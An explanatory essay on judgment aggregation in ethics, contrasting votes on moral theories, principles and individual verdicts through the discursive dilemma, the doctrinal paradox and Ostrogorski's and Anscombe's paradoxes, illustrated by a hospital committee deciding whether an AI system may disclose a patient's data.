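# Voting on moral theories or voting on individual cases: how collective ethical judgments can be combined

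## How a group can accept the reasons and reject the verdict

Judgment aggregation is the study of how a group can combine its members' yes-or-no judgments on connected questions into one collective set. It matters in ethics because hospital boards, courts, legislatures and companies that build AI must act on moral questions that divide their members. Such a group can vote on a moral theory, a general account of right and wrong such as utilitarianism. It can also vote on principles, which are single general moral claims, or on verdicts, which are judgments about what may or must happen in a particular case. The same people can reach opposite decisions depending on which of these they vote on, even if each of them reasons without error.

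Suppose a hospital's AI system holds patients' records. A patient is unconscious, a relative has asked for some of the patient's data, and a committee of three must decide whether the system may release it. All three members agree that the system may release the data if and only if the hospital can presume the patient's consent (p) and the release would prevent serious harm (q). They disagree about whether these two conditions hold.

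| | Can the hospital presume consent? (p) | Would disclosure prevent serious harm? (q) | May the system disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every member's row is consistent with the rule, but the bottom row is not. The committee holds by two to one that the hospital can presume consent, by two to one that disclosure would prevent serious harm, and by two to one that the system may not disclose. Given the rule, those three judgments cannot all be true, so the committee fails the requirement of collective consistency. This is the discursive dilemma, in which majorities accept every premise of an argument but a majority rejects its conclusion.

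Any two of the committee's majority judgments are consistent. For example, the committee can presume consent and still refuse disclosure if it expects no serious harm. The contradiction appears only when all three judgments are combined, and List (2009) points out in *The theory of judgment aggregation* that this is exactly the condition under which majority voting can produce inconsistent judgments. The problem cannot arise if a group votes on a single question or on several unrelated ones.

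This happens because each majority is made up of different people. Members 1 and 2 form the majority on consent, members 1 and 3 form the majority on harm, and only member 1 belongs to both. With more premises, there may be no one who belongs to every majority. In *Aggregating sets of judgments*, the philosophers List and Pettit (2002) imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the equipment is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so every condition passes by two votes to one, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

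The hospital committee can avoid contradicting itself by not voting on some of the questions. Under the premise-based procedure, it votes on consent and on harm and derives the conclusion from the results. Both premises pass, so the system discloses the data, although two of the three members think it should not. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the committee votes only on disclosure, and the system keeps the data private. The committee avoids contradiction because it has taken no position on consent or harm, but the members have no shared reason to give if the relative asks why the answer was no. One member thinks they could not presume consent, and another thinks no serious harm was in prospect. In List and Pettit's terms, a group that derives its conclusion logically secures collective rationality but may have to override what most members think about some question, while a group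 that follows its members on every question secures individual responsiveness but risks an irrational set of views.

### From the courtroom to any group

Modern scholarship on the problem began in law. In *Unpacking the Court*, Kornhauser and Sager (1986) complained that theories of adjudication treated judges as if they decided alone, although appeal judges almost always sit in panels. They describe a criminal appeal on two grounds, a coerced confession and an improperly selected jury, either of which would be enough to overturn the conviction. Judge A accepts only the complaint about the confession, judge B accepts only the complaint about the jury, and judge C accepts neither. If the panel votes on each ground separately, both fail by two votes to one and the conviction stands, even though two of the three judges believe the trial was defective. Kornhauser and Sager thought this result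 was unfair to the defendant, but they also saw an advantage in it, because agreement on grounds helps a court treat similar cases alike.

In the disclosure case, both conditions had to hold, and voting on the premises produced a yes that most members opposed. In the appeal, either reason is enough, so voting on the premises can produce a no that most members oppose. If the hospital's rule had allowed disclosure on either ground alone, voting on the premises could have blocked a release that a majority favoured. Which procedure is more cautious therefore depends on whether the rule requires both reasons or only one.

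In the best-known legal example, which came later, a plaintiff sues for breach of contract. The defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and three judges divide as the hospital committee does. Mongin (2012), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, corrects List's attribution of this case to the 1986 article. Kornhauser first defined the "doctrinal paradox" in 1992, and it became central in a 1993 article he wrote with Sager, which used the contract case to illustrate it. Kornhauser and Sager argued there that neither way of counting votes is always better, and that a court facing the paradox should choose its method openly and deliberately.

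List mentions a similar earlier example that Vacca published in 1921, and Mongin traces the idea to Condorcet. In 1785, Condorcet treated a voter's ranking as a set of accepted propositions ("A is preferable to B", and so on) and observed that the propositions a majority accepts can be inconsistent with one another.

Pettit (2001) generalised the problem in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*. He preferred "discursive" to "doctrinal" because the problem can arise in any group that decides on the basis of reasons, with or without legal doctrine, and "dilemma" to "paradox" because the group must choose between two options that each have a drawback. Pettit favours using the premises where a group can. List and Pettit then listed bodies at risk, including promotions committees, trusts, churches and political parties, and noted that the votes can happen on different days. A party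 may promise lower taxes in January and higher defence spending in June, each by majority vote, and discover in September that its members will not support the cuts elsewhere that the two promises require. An ethics committee that rules on consent one year and on confidentiality the next can face the same problem.

Mongin objects to treating the lawyers' doctrinal paradox and the philosophers' discursive dilemma as the same problem. On his account, the doctrinal paradox is a disagreement between two methods of deciding a case, while the discursive dilemma is a contradiction within the group's own set of judgments. The hospital committee exhibits both, and most writers do not separate them sharply. Mongin's other objection matters more for ethics. List and Pettit's formal treatment has the group vote on the rule connecting reasons to outcome as one more proposition, and Mongin doubts that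 judges are in a position to vote on the law in this way. Members of an ethics committee often are in that position with their own rules, because they are not given a doctrine and may disagree about the moral principle as much as about the facts.

The dilemma still arises after that change. In an example from List (2012), in *Judgment aggregation*, a government votes on whether it can afford a deficit, whether it should spend more on education if it can, and whether it should spend more on education. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example with the same structure, in which three experts forecast greenhouse gases and Arctic ice in 2050. In a hospital version, the committee votes on a fact (disclosure would prevent serious harm), a principle (if disclosure would prevent serious harm, the system may disclose) and the verdict. One member accepts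 all three. Another accepts the fact but rejects the principle, and the last accepts the principle but denies the fact, so both reject the verdict. The committee has then accepted the fact and the principle by majority vote, but rejected the verdict that follows from them. List and Pettit went on to prove that every voting rule that shares a few basic features with majority voting can fail in the same way.

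One might object that moral views are really preferences, and that nobody expects a group's preferences to follow from reasons. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, agree about preferences and give the example of three friends choosing a restaurant. Two of them want the bistro, so they should go there. It doesn't matter that a majority would choose by quality of food and that a different majority thinks the rib house cooks better. Moral disagreement is different, as Kornhauser and Sager had argued in 1986. If X holds that every human life has equal value and Y holds that one need value no life but one's own, each thinks the other is mistaken, whereas a person who prefers meat does not think a person who prefers fish is mistaken. Even a sceptic who bases ethics on bare preference has to accept that some conclusions follow from a given starting point and others do not, which is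 enough for the dilemma to arise.

### Theories, principles and verdicts

The contrast between reasons and outcomes comes from courts. In ethics, a group can also vote on complete moral theories. This differs from a premise-based procedure, though the two are easily confused because both start from general claims.

A theory vote selects one complete moral theory, which then decides every case. Dietrich and List describe a formal counterpart. Under what they call global plurality rule, each member submits a full set of answers and the group adopts whichever full set the most members submitted. Under issuewise plurality rule, the group takes the most common answer to each question separately. Enlarge the hospital committee to seven, all of whom accept the original rule:

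| Members | p | q | Disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | No | No |
| Two | No | Yes | No |
| Two | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Consent passes by five votes to two and harm by four to three, so under the premise-based procedure the group releases the data. Under global plurality, the group adopts the package held by the three members in the top row, and the data stay private. This commits the group to denying that disclosure would prevent serious harm, although four of the seven members believe it would.

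If the two members in the middle row change their minds only about consent, they join the bottom row, whose package then wins with four votes. The group's official answer on harm changes from no to yes, although nobody has changed their mind about harm. This violates what Dietrich and List call issuewise independence, the requirement that the group's answer to a question depend only on members' answers to that question.

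Voting on packages has the advantage of consistency. The winning set of answers is always one that some member submitted, so if every member is consistent, the winner is too. A premise-based procedure assembles its set from separate votes, and the result may be a set that no member holds. In the workplace example, it commits the workers to the view that the danger is serious, the equipment is effective, the loss is bearable and the pay sacrifice should be made, a combination that none of them accepts. The analogy between packages and theories is imperfect, since a package answers only the questions on the list, while a moral theory also gives verdicts in cases that no one has yet considered.

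In a principle vote, people vote on general claims one at a time. *Collective Constitutional AI*, a project of the AI company Anthropic, is a recent example. A constitution here is a written list of principles used to train or judge a model's behaviour. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the researchers gathered suggestions from about a thousand people through Polis, an online deliberation platform, and reduced them to 75 principles. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats such constitutions as judgment aggregation over principles and their applications, and asks who settles conflicts and ties.

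Those questions arise because a group that votes on principles has adopted a premise-based procedure only when it has also settled how verdicts follow from them. The hospital committee had a rule that turned any pair of answers on consent and harm into a verdict. A list of 75 principles comes with no such rule, so when two of them point in opposite directions, the group needs some other way to decide. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) sets out a way to measure how much such a list leaves undecided. It holds the principles fixed and varies the method of combining them: a language model reads the whole list and judges the case, or each principle counts as a vote and the majority wins, or the applicable principle with the best record of accuracy takes priority. The more often these methods give different verdicts on the same case, the more the list leaves to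 whoever applies it.

In a verdict vote, the group votes on each case and on nothing more general. Kornhauser and Sager's 1986 article shows how far the results can depart from any theory. Judge A thinks that commercial speech has no constitutional protection and that the state may regulate other speech if it is neutral about content and has a legitimate concern. Judge B thinks all speech is absolutely protected. Judge C thinks that the non-commercial speech of human beings is absolutely protected, that the state may reasonably regulate commercial speech, and that corporations have no protection. The judges must rule on three laws.

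| | Ban on misleading advertisements | Ban on leaflets in public places | Ban on corporate referendum campaigning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Uphold | Uphold | Strike down |
| Judge B | Strike down | Strike down | Strike down |
| Judge C | Uphold | Strike down | Uphold |
| Majority | Uphold | Strike down | Strike down |

The court's pattern of rulings matches no judge's doctrine. It is stable, in that the court would rule the same way if the same law came back, but it need not reflect any single conception of free speech. The court could ensure that it did by adopting one judge's doctrine whole, but a majority would then reject that doctrine's verdict on one of the three laws. Judge A's doctrine upholds the leaflet ban, judge B's strikes down the advertising ban and judge C's upholds the referendum ban, and in each case the other two judges disagree.

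### Who votes, and on what

In all these examples the voters are people. In related work on how one agent should act when unsure which moral theory is correct, the theories themselves get the votes. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes an imaginary parliament whose delegates represent moral theories, in numbers proportional to the agent's credence (degree of confidence) in each. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) applied a related idea, called "Proportional Say", to the design of learning systems. Under this principle, a theory's influence on the choice of action should depend only on the agent's credence in it, not on the size of the numbers the theory uses to score actions.

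In both proposals the theories vote on which action to take, so neither is a vote on the theories themselves. The difference matters in practice when designers weight each theory by the share of people who endorse it instead of by one agent's credence, as some AI work does. Suppose 40 per cent of a population hold a theory that permits the hospital's disclosure, while 35 per cent and 25 per cent hold two other theories that both forbid it. A plurality vote on the theories selects the most popular one, and the hospital discloses the data. If the theories instead vote on the action by simple majority, weighted by those shares, disclosure loses by 60 to 40. A direct vote on disclosure would give the same tally if each person voted as their theory directs.

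## Voting on principles and deriving the verdicts

If the hospital committee votes only on disclosure, it can refuse the relative's request but has no shared reason to give for refusing. The argument for the premise-based procedure starts from the idea that a group with power over other people owes them such a reason.

Pettit's argument for voting on principles starts from a republican theory of freedom, which holds that people are free only if nobody can interfere arbitrarily in their lives. Elections do not secure this freedom, because a majority can dominate a minority and officials can impose their own will through how they interpret the majority's decisions. People therefore also need the power to contest decisions, which means being able to learn the reasons, question them and expect a fair hearing. They can contest a decision only if the group is what Pettit calls "conversable", meaning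 that others can take its stated reasons at face value and hold it to them later.

A group that votes on premises and then follows them is conversable in this sense. Pettit illustrates the problem with voting only on the conclusion by imagining himself as three selves deciding whether to buy a Volvo. His economic self wants a car but finds a Volvo too expensive. His ecological self would rather have no car, but agrees that a Volvo is the best kind. His social self wants a car and wants it to be a Volvo. If the selves vote only on the purchase, he does not buy, yet if anyone asks for his reasons, he will say that a car is desirable and that a Volvo is the one to get. Arguing with such a person would be pointless, because changing his mind about the reasons would not change his decision.

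Pettit gives three reasons why it is not enough for members to answer for themselves, as judges on a panel often do by publishing separate opinions that a losing party can examine. The first two are practical. Groups outlast their members, and many groups are too large for anyone to question the members individually. The third reason is more important. When the hospital committee votes on disclosure alone, the result depends both on which conditions the majority accepts and on how far the majorities overlap. The relative has no way to contest the overlap, because it is not a reason for or against releasing anyone's data. Under the premise-based procedure, the overlap does not affect the result.

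Pettit also thinks that voting on premises makes it harder for members to act on prejudice or be lazy. When members vote directly on disclosure, someone who dislikes the relative can vote against it without saying which condition fails, and a member who finds one condition unmet need not think about the other. Voting on premises requires members to vote on each condition, although a member who cares only about the outcome can still misreport their views.

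Some groups never promise anyone reasons, and their members are content to agree on what to do while differing about why. Pettit argues that even these groups cannot avoid the problem for long, because their past judgments will eventually bear on a new case. The group must then follow those judgments, disown some of them or contradict itself. Kornhauser and Sager group Pettit with the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who holds under his ideal of "integrity" that a political community should be as constant and coherent in its moral choices as one would hope a single person to be. In *The Two Roles of Deliberation in Democracy* (2024), Pettit still counts civic republican reasons among those for giving deliberation an important place in democracy.

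Pettit acknowledges that his argument has limits. It does not apply to a whole electorate, whose members will rarely agree on which considerations are relevant. It also falls slightly short of establishing the premise-based procedure, because a group whose premises conflict with its verdict can keep the verdict and give up a premise. The argument requires only that the group's public reasons fit its actions, and deriving verdicts from premises is the simplest way to achieve that.

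### How much a group should decide together

Theorists disagree about whether a group should have public reasons at all. *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (List, 2006) describes two opposed accounts of democratic decision. On the minimal liberal account, a group should decide only what to do, and its members should keep their reasons private. On the comprehensive deliberative account, the group should also decide why to do it.

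The minimal liberal thinks public reasons are unnecessary once enough people agree on an action, often unattainable, and sometimes damaging. A state can protect human rights without ruling on where the rights come from, and a ruling would alienate citizens who support them on other grounds. If a legislature declared that it was protecting a habitat out of respect for God's creation, it would offend atheists who had welcomed the protection. The deliberative democrat answers that a majority may act on a passing passion or on no reason at all. The deliberative democrat therefore wants the group to support its decisions with reasons it has decided on publicly, and to keep all of its reasons and decisions coherent with one another.

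The minimal liberal account supports the conclusion-based procedure, and the comprehensive deliberative account supports the premise-based procedure. The dispute between them therefore affects both what a group decides and whether it explains its decision.

List treats both accounts as extremes and places most actual theorists between them. John Rawls, for example, would have citizens settle "political" reasons, which people with different worldviews can share, but not "metaphysical" ones. A vote on moral principles can also fall between the extremes. A utilitarian and a believer in natural rights may both accept that a hospital should not release records without consent, though they would never agree on why. Voting on that principle commits them to more than a single verdict, but much less than a moral theory.

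### Cases nobody voted on

Principles also apply to cases that have not yet come up, which is probably their main practical attraction. If the committee adopts the rule that the system may disclose data when the hospital can presume consent and disclosure would prevent serious harm, it has settled every future case in which someone can establish those two facts. Not every premise does this. For example, a finding that a particular patient would have consented settles a fact about that patient only.

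If the right answer depends on ten yes-or-no features of a case, there are 1,024 possible combinations. A committee that votes case by case must vote again whenever a new combination arises, and its latest answer may clash with an earlier one. A committee with a rule covering all ten features only has to find out which are present. This difference matters most when decisions come faster than any committee can meet, as they do for an AI model with a written constitution.

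The same reach makes principles risky. Members who voted to presume consent with unconscious patients in mind have also voted to presume it for patients they never thought about. A committee that applies its principles to such a case may reach a verdict that few of its members would have supported if they had foreseen the case.

### A verdict that every member rejects

A group that votes on principles may even reach a verdict that none of its members supports. This happened to the three workers in section one, and it happens to the committee below, whose rule allows disclosure only if three conditions hold.

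| | Can the hospital presume consent? | Would disclosure prevent serious harm? | Can the hospital trust the relative with the data? | May the system disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unanimously |

Each condition passes by two votes to one. The premise-based procedure therefore leads to the data's release, although all three members think this would be wrong.

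Nehring (2005), in *The (Im)Possibility of a Paretian Rational*, gives the same pattern for three judges who must find a duty of care, negligence and causation before they award damages. Nehring regards this as a more serious problem than the ordinary discursive dilemma. Anyone who cares about reasons should expect them to change some decisions, so sometimes overruling a majority on the basis of reasons is not a serious problem. Overruling a unanimous group violates the Pareto principle, which in its simplest form is that if every member prefers one option to another, the group should prefer it too. The group also can't claim to know something its members don't, because the members' unanimous verdict stands even if they all know one another's opinions.

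For a rule that requires every condition, a higher threshold ensures that the verdict has at least one supporter. With three conditions, the committee can require each one to win more than two-thirds of the votes. If all three pass, fewer than a third of the members reject each of them, so at least one member must accept all three. With K conditions, each must win more than 1 − 1/K of the votes, which is 90 per cent for a list of ten. If 60 per cent of a large population accepts each of ten conditions, and people's answers to the ten are unrelated, every condition passes by simple majority, but only about 0.6 per cent of people accept them all and more than 99 per cent reject the verdict.

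Where any one reason is enough, the threshold has to be lowered instead. In List's habitat example, three legislators all want to create a national park, one for scientific reasons, one for religious reasons and one for economic reasons. Each reason fails by two votes to one, so under the premise-based procedure there is no park. To prevent this, the legislature would have to accept a reason that only a third of its members support. Nehring shows that with three or more premises, no set of thresholds can protect unanimous verdicts under both kinds of rule, and Mongin independently proved a related theorem. Nehring does not find this very troubling, since a group can adapt its thresholds to the decision in front of it. A group that votes on general principles has more difficulty doing so, because it votes only once, and the same principle may later be one of several necessary conditions in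 some cases and a sufficient reason in others.

For many rules, no threshold works. Suppose the system may disclose if at least two of four conditions hold: consent, prevention of serious harm, a trustworthy relative, and data that is not sensitive. All three members agree that the data is not sensitive. One also believes there is consent, another that disclosure would prevent serious harm, and the third that the relative is trustworthy. Each member therefore finds two conditions met and favours disclosure, but only one condition wins a majority, so the committee refuses. To be sure of never refusing what everyone would grant, the committee needs thresholds that average no more than a third, but to be sure of never granting what everyone would refuse, it needs thresholds that average at least a half.

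Nehring's general theorem covers rules in which no single premise is necessary or sufficient for the verdict. If such a rule depends on at least five premises, and the group settles each premise by a separate vote, then every method except dictatorship will overturn a unanimous verdict for some combination of opinions. Moral decisions that weigh many considerations tend to have this form. The theorem does not imply that such combinations are common, and exact unanimity is rare in a large group. But defenders of premise-based voting cannot fix the problem by choosing a different voting threshold. Nehring describes methods that do respect unanimity by considering premises and verdict together, but under them the judges' collective finding on negligence can change when judges change their minds only about duty.

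### The choice of premises

The procedure also gives different answers depending on what counts as a premise. Pettit discusses a retrial case in which three judges divide as the judges did in Kornhauser and Sager's criminal appeal. The two complaints concern inadmissible evidence and a forced confession, and each fails two to one. But the court could treat "the trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession" as a single premise, which would pass two to one and give the defendant a retrial.

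The original hospital committee can do the same. It discloses if it votes separately on consent and harm, but not if it votes on whether both conditions hold. Merging all the premises into one turns the premise-based procedure into the conclusion-based procedure, so a group that has decided to vote on premises must still decide how to divide them.

Keeping the number of premises fixed does not help either. The committee could ask whether the hospital can presume consent, and then whether the consent and harm conditions are either both met or both unmet. Two yeses would still imply that the system may disclose, and any other pair of answers would still imply that it may not. But only member 1 accepts the second premise, so it fails and the data stay private. Nobody would naturally put the question this way, but the two questions are logically just as good as the original pair. A defender therefore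 needs grounds other than logic for saying that some questions are the right ones to ask.

So far the premises have at least been compatible with one another. General principles may not be. Suppose a committee votes on these three claims:

- The system must always keep a patient's confidence.
- The system must always warn a person whom it knows to be in danger.
- Sometimes the only way to warn a person in danger is to break a patient's confidence.

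Anyone who thinks a system must be able to fulfil all its duties together can accept any two of these claims, but not all three. If each member rejects a different one, all three pass. When the case described in the last claim arises, the committee's principles require the system both to speak and to stay silent.

Voting on a ranking of the principles, the obvious remedy, can go wrong in the same way. Three members might rank the principles, from highest to lowest, as privacy, safety, fairness; safety, fairness, privacy; and fairness, privacy, safety. Majorities would then place privacy above safety, safety above fairness, and fairness above privacy, so no principle would rank highest.

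Dietrich, in *Judgement aggregation*, proved that a generalised premise-based procedure is possible if the premises are logically independent, meaning that any combination of answers to them is consistent. The elements of a legal claim meet this condition more easily than moral principles, which are broad and tend to conflict. Even with independent premises, the procedure can overturn a unanimous verdict. Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The Premiss-Based Approach to Judgment Aggregation*, asked when a group can vote premise by premise and still respect unanimity on the conclusions. They showed that this depends on how the premises are connected to one another and to the other propositions at issue, and identified the conditions under which only a dictatorship can do both.

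### Whether agreement for different reasons counts

Defenders can question whether a unanimous verdict deserves so much respect. List describes a criminal court whose three judges each believe that the defendant committed a different one of three crimes, and all think that the defendant should go to prison. The votes have the same pattern as the legislators' votes on the habitat, but here it seems right to follow the premises and let the defendant go, because the court has not found the defendant guilty of any crime.

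*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) gives a general argument for this attitude. Unanimity is "spurious" when people agree on a preference but not on the reasons for it. Mongin assumes that everyone involved is reflective and can defend their preferences, so the problem lies in how the reasons are spread across the group, not in bad reasoning by anyone. Suppose everyone wants a certain bridge. That alone does not show that the bridge should be built, because the preferences may reflect mere taste or ignore its effect on trade. An impartial observer needs a reason to favour the bridge, and must draw it from the citizens' reasons as well as their preferences. When those reasons conflict, Mongin argues, the citizens' agreement does not compel the observer to share their preference.

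Later work on decisions under uncertainty has taken up the idea. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) traces a family of impossibility theorems to spurious unanimity, in which people agree only because their differences in taste and belief cancel out. *Spurious unanimity revisited* draws a more modest lesson than Mongin does, arguing that an observer may need only information about preferences if they look beyond the two options being compared.

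The argument helps the premise-based procedure less than it might seem to. Mongin distinguishes preferring something from deciding on it, and says that spurious agreement is probably a problem for the principle that citizens' unanimous decisions should stand, but not one serious enough to call it into question. A committee that has voted unanimously against disclosure has arguably made a decision, so an opponent of the procedure can accept everything Mongin says about preferences and still object when the system releases the data. The three members also agree that at least one condition fails, and disagree only about which one.

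Nehring's reply addresses this last point more directly. If the evidence on consent, on harm and on the relative's character is entirely separate, the members' answers to the three questions already contain everything relevant to disclosure, and their shared verdict adds nothing. In another committee, two members might accept all three conditions while the third rejects all three. Each condition would again pass by two votes to one, but now a majority would favour disclosure. The two committees differ only in which person holds which combination of views. If the three questions really are separate, it is hard to see why that should matter to the patient.

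The strength of Nehring's reply therefore depends on whether the verdict is only an inference from the premises, and in ethics it often isn't. A member may feel sure that this disclosure would be wrong and only afterwards look for the condition that fails. If three members do this and settle on different conditions, they have still noticed something in common, but votes on the premises won't reflect it. So the reply is strong for committees that combine findings from distinct bodies of evidence, and weaker for those whose members trust their judgment about the case more than their explanation of it.

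Nehring also thinks the answer depends on whose interests are at stake, and illustrates this with an investment. Two people can back a project that returns ten times their outlay if two independent events both happen, and nothing otherwise. They should invest only if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. One gives the events probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, and the other gives 10 and 90. Each puts the chance of success at 9 per cent and would decline. If they average their estimates for each event, they get 50 per cent for each and a 25 per cent chance that both happen, so they should invest.

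If the money is their own, Nehring thinks they should decline, because overruling both of them would be paternalistic. If they are trustees of a fund for a child, their wishes don't count and their opinions matter only as evidence, so the group may rightly invest. Nehring admits it is odd that either trustee acting alone would rightly refuse an investment that the two together should make.

A hospital ethics committee resembles a board of trustees, since the data belong to someone else. The case is mixed when the public votes on principles that will govern how institutions treat the voters themselves, and a verdict that all the voters reject is then much harder to defend.

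### Choosing premises without choosing the result

The choice of premises is less of a worry when an outside authority fixes them before anyone knows how the votes will fall, as happens in many groups. A promotions committee gets its criteria from its employer, a trust gets its instructions from its founder, and a court applies the law. Where no authority has fixed the premises, a group can test them using Nehring's notion of separate evidence. Duty, negligence and causation are good premises because different facts bear on each. Whether consent and harm "stand or fall together" is a bad premise, because nobody could investigate it without investigating consent and harm.

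List would let the answer vary with the kind of decision. In the criminal case, the court should give priority to the charges, because they justify punishment and because a wrongful conviction is the error most worth avoiding. In a retrial case, it should give priority to the conclusion, because the error to avoid is denying a retrial to someone who deserves one. In the habitat case, the legislature should vote only on the park, not on the reasons for it. The same pattern of votes then leads to an acquittal, a retrial and a park. This is defensible if the group states its policy for each type of case beforehand, but if it waits to see the votes, it can call whichever result it dislikes the error most worth avoiding.

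The same problem affects a proposal that Pettit attributes to Kornhauser and Sager's 1993 article. When there is doubt about how to count, the judges would vote on which procedure to use and justify their choice with considerations that a majority accepts. Pettit welcomes this as a way of deciding on reasons at a higher level. But if the hospital committee held such a vote after seeing its members' opinions, the two members who oppose disclosure could choose the conclusion-based procedure and win, so the vote on procedure would in effect be a vote on disclosure. The committee can avoid this only by choosing the procedure before it sees those opinions.

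Even choosing the questions in advance is not neutral between moral views. The hospital's rule treats consent and harm as separate conditions. A utilitarian member might say that consent matters only because ignoring it tends to make people worse off, and would ask the committee only whether disclosure would do more good than harm. A member who believes in a right to privacy would want to settle consent before discussing benefits. If the members cannot agree on a list of questions, they must either adopt one that some of them think is mistaken or first settle which moral theory the questions should come from.

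## Choosing one moral theory for every case

A group that votes on a theory doesn't have to choose which questions to vote on, because the winning theory determines which features of every later case matter. The main attraction is coherence. A theory is worked out as a whole, unlike a set of views assembled from separate votes, so the group's verdicts will be as coherent as the theory itself. The verdicts will also be predictable, since a relative who knows the committee's theory and the facts can work out the answer before asking. How predictable they are depends on the theory. Anyone can apply a short list of absolute prohibitions, but utilitarianism requires forecasting consequences, and two careful people may forecast differently.

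Still, few people recommend this approach. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, distinguishes three ways for an AI system to handle moral disagreement: it can look for a fair compromise, treat people's opinions as evidence of the moral truth, or apply a moral theory and largely ignore the disagreement. If the theory is true, applying it gives the right answer every time. But designers can only apply the theory they believe to be true, which Robinson considers risky and unprincipled. A vote answers part of this objection, because the designers no longer impose their own favourite theory. But the group may still choose the wrong theory, and unlike a wrong vote on one case, that mistake is repeated wherever the theory goes wrong.

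### A theory that wins the vote and loses every case

Suppose theories X and Y disagree about three cases. Five people vote, and each backs the theory that fits most of their own verdicts.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Theory backed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | X | X | Y | X |
| Voter 2 | X | Y | X | X |
| Voter 3 | Y | X | X | X |
| Voter 4 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Voter 5 | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Majority | Y | Y | Y | X |

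Theory X wins by three votes to two, yet theory Y's verdict wins every case by the same margin, a pattern known as Ostrogorski's paradox. According to Grandi's *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014), Rae and Daudt isolated the pattern in 1976 and named it after Ostrogorski, who had published a treatise in 1902 on the failings of representation by political parties. In the political version, voters choose between two parties that disagree about economic, social and foreign policy.

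The paradox arises because a vote for a theory counts the same whether the voter agrees with it in two cases or in all three. Each of X's supporters rejects a different one of its verdicts, while Y's supporters accept all of Y's. As a result, nine of the fifteen individual verdicts in the table favour Y.

With more voters and cases, the gap can be much wider. For example, there might be 101 voters and 101 disputed cases, with 51 voters agreeing with X in 51 cases each and the other 50 never agreeing with it. X wins the theory vote by 51 to 50. But if its supporters' agreement is spread evenly over the cases, only 25 or 26 people accept X's verdict in any one of them, and about three-quarters reject it. The result can't get much worse than this because, as Fritsch and Wattenhofer (2022) point out in *The Price of Majority Support*, if at least half the voters agree with a set of verdicts on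 at least half the cases, those verdicts must match at least a quarter of all individual opinions.

The five voters might try to repair X by amending it. A majority would replace X's verdict with Y's in case 3, then in case 2, then in case 1, each time by three votes to two. The group would then hold Y, which loses to X by three votes to two. *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023) explains why this cycle arises. Only the package of case-by-case majority verdicts could beat every other package in a pairwise vote, so if it loses to any rival, no package beats all the others.

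Here the majority package, YYY, loses to its exact opposite, so the example is also an instance of Anscombe's paradox, named after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting* (2025) treats Anscombe's paradox as more extreme than Ostrogorski's, because Ostrogorski's requires only that the majority package lose to some other package.

Fritsch and Wattenhofer prove that there is always a package that has majority support and follows the majority on slightly more than half the topics. In the example, the group could take Y's verdict in cases 1 and 2 and X's in case 3, and four of the five voters would agree with two of the three verdicts. A political party can adopt any three policies, but a set of verdicts chosen to win votes may not follow from any moral theory, and the group would then lose the coherence it wanted.

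Deciding each case by majority vote cannot produce Anscombe's paradox if the majorities average at least three-quarters of the voters across the cases. In the five-voter example they average 60 per cent. The risk therefore comes from cases that divide people fairly evenly, which are also the cases for which a group is most likely to want a theory.

### What a vote for a theory means

With two theories, the paradox arises only if some voters, like voters 1, 2 and 3, back a theory that they partly reject. If every voter followed their chosen theory in every case, the tally in each disputed case would match the tally for the theories. X would then win the theory vote and every disputed case by three to two.

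Pigozzi (2005), in *Two aggregation paradoxes in social decision making*, compares Ostrogorski's paradox with the discursive dilemma. The group's judgments contradict one another in the discursive dilemma, whereas in Ostrogorski's paradox the result changes with the level at which the group adds up the votes. Pigozzi argues that the two problems nevertheless have a similar structure and call for the same remedy, and addresses both with an operator that AI researchers designed to merge sets of beliefs.

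Grandi makes the shared structure explicit by adding a fourth question, whether the voter backs X, and a rule that a voter backs X if and only if they side with X in at least two of the three cases. Every voter obeys the rule but the majority breaks it, just as the hospital committee's majority broke its rule about consent and harm. Both rules link three questions at once. Majorities cannot break a rule that links only two questions, because any two majorities share a member, and that member would have broken the rule too.

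Whether the five voters have contradicted themselves depends on what they meant by backing a theory. People can support a party without agreeing with all its policies, but anyone who says a moral theory is correct has accepted its verdicts. If voter 1 thinks X is correct, they cannot consistently side with Y in case 3. Voters 1, 2 and 3 may each give up the verdicts that conflict with X, in which case the paradox disappears. Or they may back X only because it comes closer than Y to what they think. Then none of them has endorsed X's verdict in every case, and a group that applies X in every case is treating the better of two theories as if it were correct.

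A defender of voting on theories can answer that people adopt a theory partly to correct their own judgments. A utilitarian who recoils from one of utilitarianism's verdicts may regard the reaction as a bias and want the group to ignore it. Voting on the theory lets that person express a considered view rather than the bias that a vote on the case would record. This is a good answer for voters who would keep the theory after seeing its verdicts. A group can find out how many such voters it has by showing everyone the theory's least welcome verdicts before the vote.

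### Three theories and no majority

With more than two theories, choosing the most popular one can lead to a verdict that most people reject, even if everyone follows their own theory in every case. If 40 per cent of people support theory X, 30 per cent support Y and 30 per cent support Z, then 60 per cent reject X's verdict on any yes-or-no question where Y and Z both disagree with X.

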